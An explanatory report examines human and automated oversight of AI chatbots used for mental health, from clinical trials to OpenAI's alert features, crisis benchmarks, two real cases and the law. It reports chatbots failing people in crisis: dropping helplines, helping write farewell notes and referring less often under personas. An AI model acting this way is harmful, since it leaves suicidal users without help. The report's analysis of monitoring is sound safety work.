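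Mo had about one hidden message in 420, compared with Therabot's one correction in 2,000. These rates don't show that Mo was more dangerous, because staff corrected Therabot for giving any medical advice, which Mo is meant to give.

Patients offered Mo rated their overall satisfaction with the conversation 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for patients who had only a doctor. They also found the information slightly clearer, while ratings for trust and empathy were about the same. Only 17% of the patients offered Mo gave ratings, compared with 24% of the doctor-only group. Those who used Mo heard from a doctor at the end, so the scores reflect both Mo and the doctor.

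Nobody rated the doctors' messages in the comparison group, so the study cannot show whether Mo made more mistakes than the doctors. One of the few dissatisfied patients in that group had written about psychological distress, and the doctor did not refer them elsewhere or offer them any options.

### What a correction can repair

Many of the errors in these trials would probably have taken hours or days to cause harm. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone at ten in the evening to double their morning tablet, a reviewer who reads the message by midnight can still prevent the harm. Once the person has taken the extra dose, the reviewer can only ask about symptoms and say what to watch for.

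The safety contacts are harder to make in time. Many patients in the 2009 study reported attempting suicide within ten minutes of first thinking of it. A doctor could meet Mo's deadline and still reach such a patient too late. During those ten minutes, the person may have only the crisis button and the chatbot's next reply, so a service has to test both as carefully as it tests its staff.

Patients may still remember a message after it is hidden. Mo's patients could also see that a message had been there, which might worry someone who had just asked about chest pain. But Mo's doctors could explain in the same chat, and they had the patient's contact details for emergencies.

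Withdrawing a message cannot fix some errors, such as when the chatbot fails to ask a question it should have asked. If a person feels brushed off and stops seeking help, an apology the next day may not bring them back.

Corrections may also have a drawback. Jacobson thinks people opened up to Therabot because they did not expect it to judge them. A call from a researcher about last night's chat reminds them that other people are reading. The call is clearly worthwhile when someone is in danger, but after a trivial error it might only make the person more guarded.

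### Whether the results apply to a chatbot that nobody checks

People checked every AI message in both trials, so neither trial measured what the checking achieved. This gap matters much more for Therabot's safety than for its effect on symptoms.

If the 28 staff contacts went to 28 different people, and each lowered that person's depression score by an extra 5 points, they would explain about 1.3 points of Therabot's 3.5-point advantage, averaged over the 106 people in the group. An extra 5 points would be a very large effect, so the true contribution was probably far smaller. The comparison with a waiting list is a bigger weakness, because almost any regular, sympathetic attention might do better than waiting.

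The safety record depends on much rarer events, and even a death would hardly have changed the average depression score. Without staff, the participants involved in the 15 safety contacts would have had only the crisis button and Therabot, though they might all have been fine. Staff thought these contacts were needed, but the trial doesn't show how many were.

A trial arm with no human checking would be hard to justify to an ethics committee. Researchers could instead randomly assign participants to two groups, with staff reading one group's messages immediately and the other's the next morning, while crisis alerts paged someone in both groups. They could then count how many people in each group had acted on bad advice before staff reached them.

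Therabot's developers do not claim that their results support an unsupervised chatbot. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said in Dartmouth's announcement that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". He said a study team has to be able to intervene, "possibly right away". Jacobson told Depresh Mode that it would not be judicious to release Therabot yet and that he wanted a larger trial first.

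Jacobson plans to reduce the checking as evidence accumulates, using risk-detection models to choose which messages a person reads. Olisaeloka and colleagues also think that reading every message is unlikely to scale. The change would eliminate most of the waiting, but it might also mean that most corrections are no longer made. A model that detects users in crisis isn't designed to flag a calm conversation in which the chatbot gives bad medical advice. To keep finding such replies, the team would need another model to check what Therabot writes, or people to read a random sample.

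### Slower checks in other studies

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, most of which reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. The reviewers call Therabot's arrangement the most rigorous. Among the exceptions, trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, and in ExpandXR a therapist watched AI characters during exposure exercises and could end the scene.

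Other teams read conversations days later. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, two researchers reviewed transcripts twice a week, so a message could wait three or four days. Staff in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* checked for alarming replies two or three times a week. That seems reasonable for advice about cravings, but it is far too slow to help someone who writes about suicidal thoughts, so the Berlin study relied on automatic detection during the conversation. Its researchers did not measure how often that detection failed.

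Alerts can bring in a clinician quickly without anyone having to read every message. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert promptly, and none met the threshold for a phone call. The researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and they acknowledge that the workload might differ with users at higher risk. In the student pilot, therapists could follow the exchanges and receive alerts, but no alert went off. This could mean that nothing dangerous happened or that the system missed something dangerous.

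Later review can help settle that question if people also read conversations that set off no alarm. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read a random sample of 600 from 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, without knowing what the automatic checks had found. They looked for suicidal or self-harm content where neither the chatbot nor its safety system had offered crisis resources. The study reports the result as a rule-of-three limit, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations.

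That limit is a share of all conversations, including those with no suicidal or self-harm content. If 2% of conversations included such content, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean the system had missed a quarter of those that did.

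## Consumer chatbots: automatic flags followed by human review

Therabot and Mo had a few hundred users between them, so staff could read everything the AI wrote. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and nobody reads most of their conversations. Companies that run general chatbots rely on software to detect users in danger and, in some cases, to pass the conversation to a person.

### From a worrying message to an alert

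The chatbot replies first, within seconds. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide methods and to suggest contacting a helpline or someone the user trusts. Separate monitoring software also checks the conversation and can trigger a crisis message or flag the conversation for a human reviewer. This software is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "possible suicide risk".

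OpenAI began sending alerts to parents in September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. If the software flags signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported at the time that these alerts would probably arrive hours after the flag.

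Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user name one adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then reads the chat and decides whether OpenAI should alert the contact. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour.

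If the woman who lost her job had named her sister, ChatGPT could have told her at 11:40 that it might contact her sister, and she might have decided to call her first. If the reviewer took the full hour, the alert would have gone out at 12:40, 25 minutes after the woman said goodnight. Her sister might have been asleep and not seen it until seven.

An hour is short compared with the most acute suicidal crises, which typically resolve within 24 to 48 hours, according to a letter from OpenAI's critics quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage*. Many people in such a crisis would still be in danger when a friend called an hour or two later. But many patients in the 2009 study reported attempting suicide within minutes of first thinking of it, and only the automatic steps are fast enough for someone who does that.

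In this report's terms, the chatbot's messages get later review, while the alert gets review before release, so if the reviewer is slow, the sister hears later. Reviewing the alert first protects users from false alarms, but it takes time when time may matter most. OpenAI could let users choose when they enrol whether an alert should go out automatically if nobody has reviewed the flag within, say, 15 minutes. Some users would accept a few false alarms in exchange for a faster alert.

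Neither alert brings a trained person into the chat. The reviewer has read what the user wrote but, by OpenAI's description, only decides whether to notify someone. The contact can phone or visit, but receives no transcript and learns only that suicide came up in a worrying way. By contrast, a crisis line supervisor can both read the conversation and take it over. OpenAI warns on its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that the feature is not an emergency service.

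Several things must go right for the alert to help. For example, if 10% of users in danger have a contact, the software flags 80% of those users, reviewers approve 90% of the flags and half of the contacts respond in time, 3.6% of users in danger would get help this way. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, persuading more people to enrol could matter more than cutting the review from an hour to half an hour.

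Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, introduced similar parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In replies reported in InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026), Google emphasised good information and helpline contacts in Gemini, while Anthropic mentioned classifiers that look for signs of crisis in real time. These measures can act faster than a human reviewer, but a user who is given a helpline number still has to call it.

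In its 2025 policy statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that reviewers could ban users who threatened others and might refer them to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

### Chatbots that recognise a crisis and give incomplete help

Most users will never have a contact or a reviewer, so much depends on the chatbot's own reply. TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI.

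Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide or self-harm. For each one, they listed what a good reply should do, such as recognising the danger, calming the person or naming a suitable service. Three AI judges then scored replies from 25 models. The researchers had already compared these judges' verdicts with those of clinicians.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action involving outside help. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a generic or incomplete one. If that sample is typical, models offered no human help in only about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis (35.3% × 5.5%).

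In 21% of the sampled conversations with several turns, the last reply left out a route to help that an earlier reply had offered, much as the chatbot in the invented case dropped the crisis line. The models' average score barely rose as the danger grew, from 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

One model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a safety filter. The model gave no reply in 34.2% of the conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. If a company used a filter like this to choose what its reviewers read, the reviewers would see many agitated users and miss most of the people planning suicide.

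Other tests also point to weaknesses in detection:

- For a study described in Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models encouraged suicide far less often than earlier versions had, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note.
- The company Mpathic tested six models in 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).
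- A consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 written cases of suicidal thinking, according to Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page from the maker of a wellness app.

*Please Reach Out* (2026) tested eight models and found that they referred users to a professional or helpline substantially less often when told to adopt a fictional persona. People who ask a chatbot to be their therapist or friend may unknowingly weaken this safeguard.

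All of these tests used invented users, and a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist like DistressBench's. A real person may ignore a 700-word reply, however complete it is.

### How many people live oversight would need

In autumn 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies that share to 900 million weekly users, which gives more than 1.35 million people a week. The share may have changed since OpenAI measured it, and it excludes people who only hint at their intent.

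Spread evenly over the week, 1.35 million people is about 190,000 a day. Crisis Text Line's 2020 figures imply about 3,400 conversations a day.

For a rough staffing estimate, suppose each ChatGPT user chats for 30 minutes a week and each overseer spends 30 hours a week watching or reading, with the rest of the working week going to breaks, training and notes. For systems that use automatic flags, suppose also that the software catches 90% of the 1.35 million users in danger, once each, that a reviewer takes five minutes to read a flag, and that joining a conversation takes half an hour.

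| Arrangement | Overseers needed |
|---|---|
| Watch every conversation, one at a time | 15 million |
| Watch every conversation, 20 at a time | 750,000 |
| Read flags and join genuine cases; software wrongly flags 1% of other users | 49,000 |
| Read flags and join genuine cases; software wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | 26,000 |
| Read flags only; software wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | 5,900 |

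Human reviewers could not watch every conversation, even at Crisis Text Line's maximum of 20 per person. It would also be a poor use of their time, because more than 99% of the conversations would contain no sign of suicidal planning, and people soon lose focus when danger is that rare.

Having people join conversations after a flag is expensive but conceivable for a company of OpenAI's size. The true number of staff would be higher than 26,000, because flags don't arrive evenly and a service that wants to answer within a minute needs spare staff at the busiest hours. It could be much lower if people joined only the most urgent cases.

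False alarms greatly affect staffing because so few users are in danger. If the software wrongly flags 1% of users who are not in danger each week, it produces about nine million false flags and 1.2 million correct ones, so about seven in every eight flags are wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the staff needed by around 22,000 without slowing the response to people in danger.

OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team. A team of 100 working at the assumed pace could read 36,000 flags a week, equal to less than 3% of the number of people in OpenAI's estimate. A small team can manage Trusted Contact and parental alerts because they cover only people who have set them up. Extending human review to everyone would require an organisation more like a national crisis service than a moderation team.

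### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and depressed, and she was seeing a therapist, but neither they nor the therapist knew she was suicidal.

She had told ChatGPT, which played a therapist she called Harry. Months after her death, her best friend found the conversations on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800 pages with NPR. The parents did not sue OpenAI.

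Speed does not seem to have been the main problem, because the conversations went on for months. Even someone who read them once a week would probably have had several chances to act before the final crisis. Detection did not fail completely either, since ChatGPT responded to the danger at least once by recommending the 988 line. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988.

ChatGPT had no way to tell her parents, her friend or her therapist what it had recognized, though all of them were in a position to help. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a trained human.

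Trusted Contact now offers part of this connection, but it might not have helped Rottenberg, who hid the depth of her distress from everyone close to her. Someone hiding distress may not give a company permission to reveal it. She might have been more willing to name a contact in the summer of 2024, when she was travelling and perhaps feeling better. A chatbot company could therefore invite people to choose a contact when they open an account, and remind them occasionally, instead of leaving the option in the settings menu.

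The contact could also have been a therapist, as with Grow Therapy's coaching tool. A general chatbot can't identify a user's therapist unless the user names them, but it could give users who mention a therapist the option of sending that person a summary before the next appointment. The summary would take days to arrive, but it would still reach someone able to help.

Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. We can't tell from the log, because it doesn't show what Rottenberg would have done without Harry. If Reiley is right, the problem began because the chatbot was so easy to confide in, and an alert would have come late. On the first day Rottenberg mentioned suicide, the chatbot might have done better to help her plan what to tell her therapist, and then to keep returning to that plan.

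### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations involving gun violence.

The system partly worked as intended. OpenAI staff reviewed the flagged account, and the company closed it. They considered referring the case to the police but decided that the conversations did not show "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack, when officials released her name.

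Accounts of what happened inside the company conflict. According to a summary by Israel National News, The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities and that its leaders decided against it. The people suing OpenAI allege that its investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended a referral. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that thirty complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the executive named in the complaints was not involved in the decision.

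Faster review would not have solved the problem on either account, because people at OpenAI had read the conversations and had about eight months to tell someone. The rule for acting was too narrow if the company's version is right, and if the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers also lacked the authority to act on their own judgement.

A test of imminence works for an emergency call, where the police have to decide whether to send a car now. It works badly for a conversation where someone describes violence but gives no date. A reviewer may be right that nothing will happen tonight and still have good reason to worry about the next year. OpenAI has since changed its criteria because users might not discuss the target, method and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred this account under the new criteria.

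Detection failed later, when the company didn't notice Van Rootselaar's second account. By closing the first account, the company had also lost its best view of what Van Rootselaar was thinking. A ban stops someone from using one account, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, and it may leave nobody in contact with them. A company that bans a user over threats should decide at the same time who, if anyone, needs to know about them.

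OpenAI could have told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, although it only later promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on, but a referral would have given them a chance to prevent it.

In December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The conversations could show how specific her statements were when the reviewers made their decision.

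Speed can still matter in other cases. These two became well known partly because they left long records and obvious missed chances. If a person opens a chatbot, writes three messages and attempts suicide ten minutes later, only a live response could help, and a journalist or a court has much less to examine afterward.

### What the law requires, and when

Illinois comes closest to requiring human review before an AI's words reach a client. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars licensed professionals from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. AI may draft recommendations or treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. The law also bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it.

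Illinois law requires treatment plans to be reviewed before release and a human therapist to conduct the conversation itself. An AI could not conduct the session even if a therapist watched live. Therabot's arrangement would also be difficult to offer as therapy in Illinois.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report the number of these referrals each year. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes SB 243 as one of the first state laws of its kind.

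New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, likewise requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. Neither state requires a person to read the conversation, so neither sets a deadline for human review. A chatbot that immediately shows a helpline number can comply with no staff on duty.

| Law | Must a person be involved? | When? |
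|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI in therapy | Yes, a licensed professional | Conducts the therapy; approves AI treatment plans before use |
| California, SB 243 | No | The chatbot refers the user after a suicidal statement |
| New York, AI companions | No | The chatbot refers the user after detecting suicidal thoughts |

Referrals are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of whether they work. A chatbot that repeats the 988 number in every reply would generate more referrals than one that persuades users to call. Regulators would learn more if companies also reported how long human reviews took, how many flags reviewers dismissed, and how often someone reached users who had agreed to a follow-up.

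The internet law clinic CIPPIC pointed out that when the Tumbler Ridge attack happened, Canada had no clear law on what an AI company must do after its software detects danger. Experts quoted in Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* saw the case as an opportunity to consider requiring companies to inform the police. Such a requirement would need a deadline and a threshold for reporting. Without a threshold, companies afraid of being sued would probably report far too much.

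A court could also create a duty. By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

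OpenAI may well be right about licensing under current law. But that leaves an awkward gap, because a company whose product millions of people use for emotional support would not have to act on these threats, though a human therapist who heard them might have had to.

### Privacy, silence and false alarms

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, partly because they think no other person will read them. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that staff review some conversations about harming others, heise online asked in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* whether the company was scanning all chats. Some users responded to the safeguards for teenagers by demanding that OpenAI treat them like adults.

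Trusted Contact partly addresses this objection because adults choose whether to use it and the contact never sees the chat. OpenAI also says that, under this feature, a conversation can go to a human reviewer only if ChatGPT has warned the user about a possible alert. The warning is fair to the user, but it may lead them to change the subject before the reviewer has learned much.

Users who fear an alert may stop mentioning suicide, and would then lose both the chatbot's crisis advice and the human review. Suppose that 5% of suicidal users seek help after an automatic message alone, and 10% do so if a person also reviews the conversation. Adding human review would lead more of them to seek help unless it caused at least half to hide their thoughts. Even a smaller share could outweigh the benefit if the users who hid their thoughts were those in the greatest danger.

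OpenAI could look for this effect by introducing the feature to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and comparing how often each group mentions suicide. A fall in one group would be a warning sign, but the company would also need to ask users about their distress, because the fall could mean that fewer people felt suicidal.

Teenagers who are distressed because of what happens at home have another reason not to confide in a chatbot, since an alert to a violent parent could put them in more danger. OpenAI says that it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager. That helps, but the parent would still learn from even a short alert that the teenager has been talking about self-harm. Letting teenagers nominate another adult to receive alerts, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would reduce the risk.

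Catching more people at risk also means more false alarms. OpenAI says it would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than stay silent. That is reasonable if false alarms are occasional, since one may lead only to an uncomfortable conversation between parent and child. But a parent who gets a third false alarm may not leave work for the fourth alert, and the teenager may move to another chatbot. Human reviewers can prevent many of these false alarms, which is the best argument for accepting some delay.

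An unwanted police visit is more serious, and fear of one may keep people from confiding in a chatbot or calling 988. OpenAI's 2025 policy avoided this for suicidal adults by not contacting the police. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has said it "may be reasonable" to notify the authorities about suicidal teenagers if their parents can't be reached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*.

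Police may still come, because OpenAI's sample alert advises contacts who are worried about immediate safety to call the emergency services. A sister who gets this message at one in the morning, can't reach the woman by phone and doesn't know what the woman wrote may feel that she has no other choice. The reviewer who read the conversation could tell her whether it mentioned a plan for that night, but she has no way to ask under the current rules. If the user agreed in advance, the company could let contacts speak to a trained person before they decide whether to call.
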